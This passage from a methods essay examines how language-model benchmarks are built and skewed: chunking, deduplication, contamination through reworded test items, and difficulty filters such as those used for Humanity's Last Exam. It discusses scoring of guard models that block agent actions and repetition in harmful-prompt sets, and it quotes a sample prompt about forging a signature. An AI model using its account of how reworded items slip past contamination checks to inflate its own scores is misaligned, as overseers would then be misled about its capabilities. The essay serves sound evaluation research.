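Jalocha and Michelsen's pipeline starts with passages of Danish and Polish law that explicitly cite another passage. A language model writes a question that should require both. The pipeline discards the question if either of two ordinary search methods ranks the right passage in its top ten, and a model checks the rest. Of 4,299 Polish candidates, 300 survived (7%), as did 158 of 3,111 Danish ones (5%). Jalocha and Michelsen read 28 questions from each set and judged that 27 Polish and 26 Danish questions needed context. Of these, 22 Polish and 24 Danish questions also matched the passage that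 the pipeline had marked as correct.

Five of the six Polish failures involved lists that the pipeline had split up by starting a new passage at every line break, which separated the items from the line introducing them. One item is only a phrase about the entity authorized to conduct medical examinations, and the introductory line says that a minister will determine this entity by regulation. The language model apparently did not account for the introductory line and generated a question about who conducts the examinations, but none of the passages contains the answer.

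*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier et al., 2025) presents a tool that writes test questions from any documents a user supplies. It starts a new passage when neighboring sentences differ enough in meaning or when the passage would become too long. A language model then receives one passage and a summary of the whole document, writes questions and answers, and quotes the passage to support each answer. The tool deletes questions whose quotations don't closely match the passage. This is a good defense against invented answers, but it also favors questions that a single passage can answer.

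YourBench joins randomly chosen passages to get questions that draw on several parts of a document. Two passages that depend on each other will rarely end up together. In a document with 40 passages, a random pair has a 1 in 780 chance of being the two that a particular question needs, and a random set of three has a 1 in 260 chance of including them. A model can still write a question that covers two unrelated passages, but the result may be two separate questions joined together.

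The tool's quality check doesn't test for this. Annotators rated about 85% of a sample of questions as valid, but a valid question had to be answerable from the supplied passages and summary alone, so one that needed the rest of the document would have failed.

Splitting material into chunks is reasonable for testing knowledge of a subject. Eight models had the same average ranking on questions that YourBench generated from Wikipedia pages as on the original questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The generated questions would be much weaker evidence of how well a model uses a long document.

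### Agent records cut into steps

AI agents usually take many actions to complete a task. Some developers use a *guard*, a model that approves or blocks each action before the agent carries it out. Testing a guard requires labels for individual actions. *ToolSafe* (2026) collects complete records of agents at work and labels each tool use as safe, controversial or significantly harmful. *ATBench* (2026) instead labels each complete record as safe or unsafe. This keeps each label with the whole record it describes, but the label can't be used to check whether a guard would have stepped in at the right moment.

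In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) examined AgentHarm-Traj, a part of the ToolSafe data with 731 steps from 197 interactions. Under ToolSafe's strict scoring, which counts controversial steps as unsafe, every step from a harmful interaction is unsafe and every step from a benign one is safe. The step labels therefore contain no more information than a single label for each interaction.

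Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups in which the same action, with the same tool and settings, appears with both labels. Unlike the isolated functions, these steps come with the user's request and the earlier history, which give a guard some basis for telling the cases apart. ToolSafe's own guard, TS-Guard, gave the unsafe cases a higher average risk score in 11 groups and the same score in the other five.

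Splitting the records also gives longer interactions more weight. The 72 harmful interactions have 7.29 steps on average, while the 125 benign ones have 1.65. Harmful tasks may take more steps, but 57 of the harmful interactions contain duplicated segment identifiers, and none of the benign ones do. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore scored the same TS-Guard answers twice, first weighting each step equally and then weighting each interaction equally. The rates of harmful cases caught and false alarms below are calculated from their published scores.

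| | Steps count equally | Interactions count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are harmful | 72% | 37% |
| Harmful cases caught | 97% | 97% |
| Benign cases wrongly flagged | 46% | 42% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 57% |
| F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| F1 for flagging everything | 0.836 | 0.54 |

The guard catches the same share of harmful cases under both weightings, and its false-alarm rate is slightly lower when interactions count equally. F1 falls because benign cases now make up most of the total, so false alarms are a larger share of the flags. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful cases caught and the share of benign cases allowed through, so it doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are. It rises slightly because the false-alarm rate is lower.

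Both F1 scores are correct. The 0.902 measures the guard's decisions across the recorded steps, so it is useful for reviewing individual tool calls in the same mix. The 0.719 is better for judging how the guard performs across users' tasks, since a task with seven steps is still one task. The 0.902 is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging every step would score 0.836.

Neither weighting measures how often the guard's flags would be correct in ordinary use, where harmful requests are presumably much rarer. If one interaction in 100 were harmful, and the guard still caught 97% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 42% of benign ones, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

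## Removing duplicates

In the ToolSafe data, long agent interactions counted for more because the builders had split them into more steps. Duplicates distort a score in the same way, since a prompt that appears ten times counts ten times. They get into collections easily because programmers copy files from one project to another and news sites reprint the same agency reports. Builders who split documents into chunks also often let neighboring chunks overlap, which *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual, 2026) identifies as a source of repeated text.

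Deduplication keeps one item from each group of near-duplicates. It can discard an item that differs from the one kept in a detail the test depends on, and it can miss copies that differ only in wording.

### Comparing two prompts

Suppose the fraud team has collected these two prompts, each 20 words long:

- Explain how I can forge my landlord's signature on this tenancy agreement before sending copies to the bank tomorrow morning.
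- Explain how I can verify my landlord's signature on this tenancy agreement before sending copies to the bank tomorrow morning.

A test of refusals needs both harmful prompts and similar safe ones. If removing duplicates leaves only the harmful prompt about signatures, a model that refuses every question about signatures looks perfectly safe. Some datasets exist to detect such excessive refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) checks for it with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that a model shouldn't reject.

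Exact hashing finds copies with the least computation. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code, so software only has to compare codes. Changing a single character almost always changes the code. Hashing therefore keeps two prompts that differ by one character, which is correct if that character changes the meaning, but it also keeps two copies of the same prompt if one has an extra comma.

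Another approach measures overlap with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of elements that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The two prompts share 19 words and contain 21 distinct words in total, so their similarity is 19/21, or 0.90. With a threshold of 0.8, the software merges them, which removes the contrast between them.

The same threshold keeps both prompts if the comparison uses sequences of five words instead. Each prompt contains 16 such sequences, and the changed word is in five of them. The prompts therefore share 11 of 21 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.52.

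A third prompt, "Show me the way to fake the signature of the man I rent from," is much the same request as the first.

| Rule | "Forge" and "verify" | "Forge" and the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Different, keeps both | Different, keeps both |
| Single words, threshold 0.8 | 0.90, merges | 0.14, keeps both |
| Five-word sequences, threshold 0.8 | 0.52, keeps both | 0, keeps both |

None of the three rules catches the rewording, and comparing single words gets both cases wrong.

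The five-word rule can also merge texts that should stay separate. If the changed word comes last, it is in only one sequence, and the similarity rises to 15/17, or 0.88, which is enough to merge the prompts. Length has an even larger effect. For two texts of n words that differ in one interior word, the similarity is (n − 9)/(n + 1), as long as no sequence repeats. It reaches 0.8 at 49 words and 0.95 at 200. The rule would therefore merge two long conversations that differ in one decisive word, even though it keeps two short prompts apart. It would also often merge a vulnerable function with its repaired version, because a repair may change very little of a long function.

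Large text collections contain many pairs like this. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four datasets for near-duplicates. One pair consists of flight advertisements that differ only in details such as the cities, countries and dates. Another consists of two Wikipedia articles that have the same opening but are about different film and television awards. Dropping one of each pair probably does little harm in training data. But if a benchmark tests knowledge of who won which award, its questions depend on the details that differ.

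### Working at scale

Comparing every pair of items takes too long in a large collection, since a million items make about 500 billion pairs. *MinHash* is a fast approximation. *SEDD* (2025) calls it a standard approach and speeds it up with graphics processors.

The software applies a hash function to every five-word sequence in a text and keeps the smallest value. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, s. The software repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into r groups of b values. It flags two texts as a possible match if all b values agree in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

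Lee and colleagues set b to 20 and r to 450, which takes 9,000 hash values per text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing training data, also lists a much lighter setting with 14 groups of nine, or 126 values. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| Similarity of the two texts | 450 groups of 20 | 14 groups of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (the two prompts) | 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 44% |
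| 0.80 | 99.5% | 87% |
| 0.90 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If two texts are moderately similar, whether both stay in the dataset is partly luck, and the odds depend on how much computing power the team had available.

Lee and colleagues then check each possible match by *edit similarity*. They divide the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, and subtract the result from one. If the score is above 0.8, they count the texts as duplicates. The "forge" and "verify" prompts differ by one edit in 20 words, so they score 0.95 and would count as duplicates. Both usually stay in the data because the MinHash step passes only about one in a thousand such pairs to this check.

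Lee and colleagues' second method deletes any passage of at least 50 tokens that appears elsewhere word for word, so it can't remove shorter texts even if they are exact copies. Many test prompts are that short, as are 90% of the texts in LM1B, a dataset of single sentences from the news.

### Comparing meanings

Software can catch rewordings by comparing *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions agree, and it equals 1 when they are the same.

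This method has a good chance of matching the "forge" prompt with its rewording. But the "verify" prompt is also about a landlord, a signature and a tenancy agreement, so its vector is probably close too. Lowering the threshold catches more rewordings but also merges more different items.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, use embeddings to shrink benchmarks so that testing takes fewer resources. The most similar pair of texts they show is two word problems about three lockers. One gives the size of the smallest locker and asks for the largest, and the other does the reverse. The answers are 40 and 3. Wang and colleagues describe the two problems as having the same arithmetic structure, which is fair. A model that solves one will probably solve the other, but a test of whether models can reverse a familiar problem would need both.

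They also remove items when models' results on them are closely correlated, even if the items look nothing alike. One such pair is a problem about silver and gold pesos and a problem about the marks on a history test. Removing such items suits their purpose because they fit a formula that predicts a model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the remaining items. A plain average over the remaining items would measure performance on a different test from the full benchmark.

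Other filters compare topics or the names of people and places. Berdyugina and colleagues found that filtering chunks by shared names made a search index about 25% to 36% smaller and kept retrieval quality close to the original. A search system often needs only one passage that contains the answer, but two test items about the same person can be completely different questions.

### From pairs to groups

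Once the software has found matching pairs, it sorts the texts into groups. Lee and colleagues put two texts in the same group if a chain of matches connects them. Their largest group in C4, a collection of web pages, had 250,933 texts.

A chain of matches can put two items in the same group even if they don't match each other. For example, a dataset might contain four 20-word prompts, each of which replaces a different word of the one before. Compared by single words, neighboring prompts have a similarity of 0.90, but the first and last share only 17 of their 23 distinct words, a similarity of 0.74. That is below the threshold of 0.8, yet all four prompts end up in one group and deduplication removes three of them.

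The order of the file can determine which item is kept. Wang and colleagues go through a dataset from top to bottom and keep the first item of any similar pair. If the fraud team did this with its harmful prompts listed first, it would always delete the harmless look-alikes. Comparing labels before deleting duplicates would prevent this and also expose label errors, since two identical prompts with opposite labels can't both be labeled correctly.

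### How often, or across how many types

Even perfect deduplication changes what a score means. Suppose the fraud team has logged 1,000 fraudulent requests, of which 600 are copies of one invoice scam and 400 are all different. A model refuses the invoice scam every time and half of the others, so it refuses 800 of the 1,000 requests, or 80%. After deduplication, it refuses 201 of 401, or about 50%.

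Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, gives a formula that connects the two scores. If d is the share of items that are surplus copies, then:

score with copies = (1 − d) × score without copies + d × score on the surplus copies

Here d is 0.599, and 0.401 × 50.1% + 0.599 × 100% = 80%. In terms of the selection formula, deduplication keeps each case with probability one divided by the size of its group.

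The 80% figure is the one a company needs to predict how often its model will refuse fraudulent requests next month, but it is useful only if the 600 copies reflect how often people make the request. They don't if a script downloaded one forum post 600 times. A developer who wants to know how many kinds of fraud the model recognizes needs the 50% figure.

Allamanis applies the same reasoning to tools for programmers. A tool that completes code as someone types should be tested without duplicates, because programmers paste duplicated files rather than retype them. The choice is harder for JsNice, a tool that suggests meaningful variable names for JavaScript code. Its developers told Allamanis that users often submit code bundled with many different versions of common libraries, so a test that reflects those users' needs should include duplicates.

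JsNice got 55.0% of variable names right on test data that included copies of its training files, and 34.4% after Allamanis removed the copies. The lower figure is a better estimate of its accuracy on entirely new code, but neither is exactly right for someone who submits a mix of new code and code that appears in the training files.

A team can get the lower kind of score without deleting anything. Allamanis suggests weighting each item by one divided by the size of its group, so that every group counts once. This keeps the variations in wording, and anyone who has the group sizes can calculate both scores from the same results.

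### Copies in both training and test data

The JsNice result also shows the effect of having copies of the same file in both the training and test data. Allamanis examined ten collections of code whose creators had all tried to remove exact copies. Surplus near-copies still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of each collection.

Their effect on scores depended on the task. All the results below except the first come from the same collection of JavaScript files.

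| Task and tool | With copies of training files | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Naming methods in Java (code2vec), F1 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Naming variables (JsNice), accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Completing identifiers (PHOG), accuracy | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Completing text strings (PHOG), accuracy | 43.9% | 25.6% |

Scores fell most on rare, specific items such as names and text strings, which are hard to predict without having seen the file. Allamanis also tested a simple language model at several sizes and found that larger versions gained more from the copies. A comparison on such data can therefore favor the model that memorizes best. In one Java collection, keeping all the files from each project on the same side of the split reduced the share of test files with a copy in the training data from about 24% to 8.9%.

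Lee and colleagues found similar overlap in ordinary text. In C4, 4.6% of the validation texts had a near-duplicate in the training data, as did 14.4% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The builders of both datasets had already removed some duplicates. For RealNews, they had hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, and copies often differ slightly at the start. In LM1B, for example, one copy of a story begins with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and another with "(AP)".

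These copies were much easier for models to predict. Lee and colleagues measured this by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 10.1 on LM1B validation sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data, and 23.6 on the rest. Only about 5% of the sentences had a near-duplicate, so the overall perplexity was 21.8, and the published score was only slightly better than it would have been without them.

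### Reworded test items

Developers use the same methods to look for contamination, by comparing test items with training data. OpenAI counted a shared sequence of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that reworded test items easily get past overlap checks. They had a language model rephrase test items repeatedly until an overlap check no longer flagged them. They then trained models on the reworded items and tested those models on the original test.

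| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

This experiment is close to a worst case. The models were trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, whereas ordinary training data would contain a few rewordings among an enormous amount of other text. The experiment shows that an overlap check can find nothing even when a score is badly inflated, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

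Yang and colleagues also found unintended rewordings of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 generated. A team that trains on another model's text can therefore contaminate its own model without copying a test.

Overlap checks also flag questions that aren't duplicates. Yang and colleagues show two algebra questions about different theorems that an overlap check matched because both offer the same four answers, from "True, True" to "False, True". Deleting flagged questions would therefore remove more sound questions in this format than in others. Their method uses embeddings to find the most similar training items, then has a strong model such as GPT-4 judge whether each is a rewording. It was more accurate on their reworded items, but its results depend on another model's judgment.

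### What benchmark builders do

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), which tests how well coding agents find the relevant parts of a program, reports its deduplication in unusual detail. Its builders pooled 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks. Removing tasks with matching repository names and issue numbers left 3,981. The builders then compared embeddings of the issue descriptions, removed tasks with a similarity above 0.90 and checked borderline cases by hand, which left 3,100.

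The first cut is easy to defend because an issue that appears in two benchmarks is a duplicate. The second cut removed 881 tasks, or 22% of those remaining, and is harder to judge. Some of these tasks may be the same issue under two different numbers. Others may be separate bugs that users described in similar words, perhaps because the project gives them a form to fill in. Comparing the correct fixes would help tell these cases apart, but the second cut compared only the descriptions.

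Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates much more cautiously in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. A model generated 50 questions with answers for each of 1,155 combinations of subject, task type and difficulty, or 57,750 in total. The pipeline converts each question to lowercase and removes it if its hash matches another's. It can also compare questions by their embeddings, but this step is optional.

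The hash ignores the answer and the difficulty level. If the model wrote "Define yield strength" for both undergraduates and professionals, the pipeline would keep only one copy, even though the two levels call for different answers. It would keep both questions if the second were worded "What is yield strength?" The released files contain 53,429 questions, 4,321 fewer than the stated total. Naser and colleagues don't report how many questions each filter removed, so duplicates may account for little of the loss. They chose a fixed number of 50 questions per combination to stop common types of question from dominating the score, but some combinations must now have fewer.

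Many MMLU questions resemble each other because they follow a school or university curriculum, so Wang and colleagues loosened the standard similarity thresholds to avoid removing too many. This was sensible, but they don't report the values, so a reader can't tell how similar two questions had to be for one to be removed. Even reported thresholds are hard to interpret. SafetyFlow's 0.75 and ContextBench's 0.90 aren't directly comparable, because different embedding models can give the same pair of texts different scores.

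Safety datasets seem to contain a lot of repetition. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the prompts within HarmBench and within AdvBench, another widely used collection of harmful requests, using a GSM8K sample of equal size as a baseline for each. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the GSM8K problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

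The GSM8K comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because short requests that open with the same few words can score as similar even when the tasks differ, while a word problem usually has its own story. This explains the 0.95 result less well.

Repetition on this scale makes a score look more precise than it is. If attacks succeed on 10% of 520 independent prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If the prompts instead came in groups of four that always gave the same result, there would be only 130 independent results, and the standard error would be about 2.6 points. A difference of three points between two models could then easily be due to chance.

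## Keeping only the questions that models get wrong

Removing repeated questions shortens a benchmark without making it harder. If good models answer nearly all the remaining questions correctly, their scores cluster near the maximum and can no longer be used to distinguish between them. MMLU reached this point when leading models passed 90%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) gives this as the reason for building Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects.

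HLE's builders tested every candidate question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. A benchmark built with this difficulty filter starts with low scores and has room to show progress. But a model's answer can differ from the key because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and the filter keeps the question in both cases.

### How a filter concentrates errors

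Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, and 500 of them (5%) have wrong answer keys. The filter model answers 80% of the other 9,500 correctly, so 1,900 of those remain. It matches a wrong key only 5% of the time, so 475 of the 500 questions with wrong keys remain. Filtering therefore raises the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to 20% of the 2,375 remaining.

| Filter model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the filtered set |
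|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 95 | 475 | 83% |

The number of faulty questions is the same in every row. A better filter model just removes more of the sound questions around them.

In general, let a be the filter model's accuracy on sound questions and m its chance of matching a wrong key. The ratio of faulty to sound questions then changes as follows:

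ratio after filtering = ratio before filtering × (1 − m) / (1 − a)

In the example, the ratio starts at 1 to 19. Filtering with a model that has 80% accuracy multiplies it by 4.75, to 1 to 4, and filtering with one that has 95% accuracy multiplies it by 19, to 1 to 1. If a question is kept only when several models all get it wrong, *a* becomes the chance that at least one of them answers a sound question correctly. That chance is higher than any single model's accuracy, so a panel usually concentrates errors more than its best member would alone.

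Human review can undo this if reviewers catch enough of the faulty questions. To get back to 5% wrong answer keys without losing any sound questions, they would have to catch 79% of the faulty ones after the 80% filter and 95% after the 95% filter. They would also be checking questions that strong models had just failed, which are probably among the hardest to check.

If errors remain in the answer key, the benchmark appears to have more headroom than it does. If half the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score 50%.

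### The case of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and screened for those that models got wrong, using models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A multiple-choice question could also pass if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Expert review reduced these to about 6,000, from which the builders made a public set of 2,500 and a private set.

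The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the builders didn't expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question at the edge of a research field.

Of the 70,000 attempts, 13,000 (about 19%) passed the filter and went to reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and nearly all of those passed, then about a quarter of the questions sent to reviewers were faulty. The share would be about 10% if 2% of attempts had wrong keys, and about half if 10% did. These figures are rough, partly because contributors could revise a question and try again, so some attempts were versions of the same question. The share of faulty questions depends heavily on the starting error rate, which nobody has measured.

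Several groups have since checked the finished questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human review and AI analysis to estimate that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only biology and chemistry questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. It then released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

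Phan and colleagues responded with their own check and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% for the whole benchmark. The difference in method may explain most of the gap between 18% and 29%. When they used one reviewer per question instead of several, their figure rose to 25%, because additional reviewers sometimes agree with the answer key.

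The two checks also count different things. An answer key can conflict with the literature and still be right, especially since HLE accepts questions based on unpublished research, and a few experts can agree on a key that is wrong.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then made the final decision.

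| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The last two rows together cover 73% of HLE, but those questions are not all necessarily wrong. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scores. The uncertain group contains questions that the team couldn't settle, often because they depend on unstated conventions or need a specialist.

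The scores give a better estimate of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the whole text-only benchmark and 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If all of the gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table. This figure isn't the share of wrong answer keys, because some revisions only repaired notation and the uncertain group may contain more errors.

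The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. They did change the gaps between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.1 points on the original questions and by 2.4 on the revised ones. Models helped to flag suspicious questions and propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they leaned toward answers that the models agreed on, some of the gain comes from the models' own influence on the corrections.

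None of these audits can show how much of the error the filter caused, because they examined only questions that had passed it and none of the attempts it rejected. The error rate might have been high before filtering, since difficult questions are hard to write correctly and some fields have disputed answers. Disputes in the literature can't explain all of the errors, though. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept as published, 37% of mathematics answers were invalid, almost the same as the 38% in biology and medicine.

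The incentives may have made things worse. Contributors could earn up to $5,000 for a question and a place among the paper's authors, but only if the models failed. Someone writing an ordinary exam who finds that every strong student gives a different answer from the key will probably recheck the key, but an HLE contributor in the same position had met the main requirement and may have had less reason to check. FutureHouse also suspected the incentive. This effect is separate from the one in the calculation, which assumes that the filter doesn't change what people submit.

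A direct test would be to have the same experts check a random sample of rejected attempts alongside the accepted ones. For the same reason, failed coding tasks are a sensible place to look for faulty tests.

### Comparing what a filter removes with what it keeps

That kind of comparison does exist for older datasets, where researchers applied a filter after people had labeled all the items. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced the filter, AFLite, in *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 items, discarded those 6,000, and used the trained model to turn each of the other 47,000 items into an embedding.

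From there AFLite works in rounds:

1. It splits the items at random many times. Each time, it trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of one part and has it predict the labels of the other.
2. It gives each item a predictability score, the share of those predictions that were correct.
3. It removes the most predictable items, provided their scores exceed a threshold, and starts again with the rest.

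It stops when too few items exceed the threshold or when the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Removing the questions that models answer correctly is meant to remove shortcuts, including ones that nobody has noticed. If a simple classifier trained only on other items can predict an item's label, the dataset probably contains a widespread cue. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues used three different models to filter SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers' writing habits had given away many labels. They then trained and tested RoBERTa on what was left.

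| Model used for filtering | RoBERTa | RoBERTa without the premise | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The middle column shows a partial-input baseline. Its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which means AFLite removed much of the leakage. RoBERTa's accuracy on whole items fell by 30 points. Training on less data explains only a little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size.

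Human accuracy also fell, and it fell further as the filter model improved. This accuracy is based on the labels that five people gave each item, so it reflects how often individuals agreed with the answer key. It dropped 10 points while RoBERTa's dropped 30, which suggests that bad labels aren't the main reason the filtered set is hard for models. People did worse either because the filter kept a larger share of doubtful items or because it removed many easy ones, which Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge it can do.

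In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used AFLite to filter the evaluation data of SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense tests with each of 18 models in turn. For SNLI and MultiNLI, they checked how many of the five original annotators had agreed on each label. Agreement was high among the items that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model they used. It was lower among the items AFLite kept, and fell almost steadily as the filter model got stronger.

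The calculation predicts this, but low agreement doesn't always mean the label is wrong. The item may instead be ambiguous, or difficult enough to trip up careless readers. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell these cases apart, but in all three, plain accuracy against a majority label is a poor way to score the item.

Filtering can make the data cleaner instead of concentrating errors. By the formula, this happens when a model matches wrong keys more often than right ones. Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on artificial data with some labels deliberately flipped, and it removed most of the flipped items. Those items also contained an artificial cue, so the classifiers could presumably predict the wrong labels from it. The errors that survive a filter are those that follow no pattern the model has learned, and a contributor's slip in a long derivation is likely to be one of them.

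### Bias against the model used as the filter

Difficulty filters also put the model used for filtering at a disadvantage, even if every answer key is correct. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and there are 100 questions that both get wrong. If a team filters with A, it keeps the 200 questions that A missed. B can answer 100 of these, so B scores 50% and A scores zero. Filtering with B reverses the scores, even though the two models did equally well on the full set.

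Scores rarely fall to exactly zero, because models don't give the same answer every time. If a model solves a question half the time, the question has an even chance of being kept after a single test, and the model has an even chance of solving it later. This is partly why GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished HLE and o1 scored 8.0%.

Phang and colleagues measured this bias by comparing each model's rank on the full data with its rank after a filter based on the same pretrained model. They trained the tested models separately from the filtering models, so no model was tested on questions filtered by an exact copy of itself. Still, every model fell in rank except the weakest ones, which were already at the bottom. The drop was usually several places out of 18.

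Rankings were also unstable among models that were not involved in the filtering. Some of this instability is noise, since a few items can change the order when scores are close. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI data, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% and nearly all were within about ten points of each other. On the two commonsense tests, where filtering lowered scores less, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones.

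The bias didn't appear in Le Bras and colleagues' experiment. RoBERTa led BERT by 5.6 points on data filtered with RoBERTa, up from 1.3 on the original data. This is probably because they also trained the models on filtered data, so RoBERTa could learn to work without the cues it had relied on. Phang and colleagues filtered only the test data, which is closer to how people evaluate finished models.

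The same problem arises when people write questions to defeat a model, a method called adversarial collection. For the inference dataset ANLI, crowd workers wrote items and saw immediately whether a model had answered them correctly. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. When Phang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large again on ordinary inference data, it scored well below chance on the last two rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. There is less evidence from such datasets, because few exist and only two of the models used to build them were among the 18 models tested.

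HLE's scores need the same care. DeepSeek R1, which was released too late to be used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, compared with o1's 8.0% on the full set. The builders had removed questions that o1 could answer, so R1's higher score is not evidence that it was the better model. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, and some of its lead over the models used in the filter comes from the same advantage. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* says that the low scores are partly by design and that small gains near zero mean little.

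Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which spreads the bias more evenly. They point out that this costs more and still favors items with low agreement. If a question is kept only when every model gets it wrong, that problem may well get worse, because the panel removes more of the sound questions than any one model would. SafetyFlow's builders used a random set of models for each prompt, which keeps the prompts from all testing the same few models' weaknesses.

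### TruthfulQA and the largest models

The bias matters most when it could explain a benchmark's main finding. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat falsehoods common in human writing. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The researchers first wrote a set of questions, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model.

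Lin and colleagues' best-known result was that larger models were generally less truthful. Removing the questions that the largest GPT-3 model gets right could by itself produce this pattern within the GPT-3 family, because questions that only a smaller model gets right stay in. Lin and colleagues raise a related possibility, that large models get some questions wrong because of weaknesses unrelated to imitating people.

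Two results in TruthfulQA suggest that the filter doesn't fully explain why larger models were less truthful. The pattern also appeared in model families that weren't used for filtering. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for instance, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models also did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the phrasing alone wasn't the cause. The filter may still have exaggerated the effect within the GPT-3 family, and GPT-Neo/J may share some of GPT-3's weaknesses because their designs are similar.

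Lin and colleagues report results separately for the filtered and unfiltered questions, a useful practice that other builders could copy. The unfiltered questions are an imperfect control, because the team wrote them after learning what fooled GPT-3. The filter used only answers that GPT-3 wrote itself, so surface cues in the answer options are a separate problem.

TruthfulQA seems to have fewer wrong reference answers than HLE. One outside researcher disagreed with 7 of 100 reference answers. Another answered 250 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that some of these discrepancies were the researchers' own mistakes. One reason for the difference, going by the calculation, is that GPT-3 was a weak filter by later standards, so it would have left most of the sound questions in place. The questions were also easier to verify, and each came with a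 source.

### When difficult test sets are worth having

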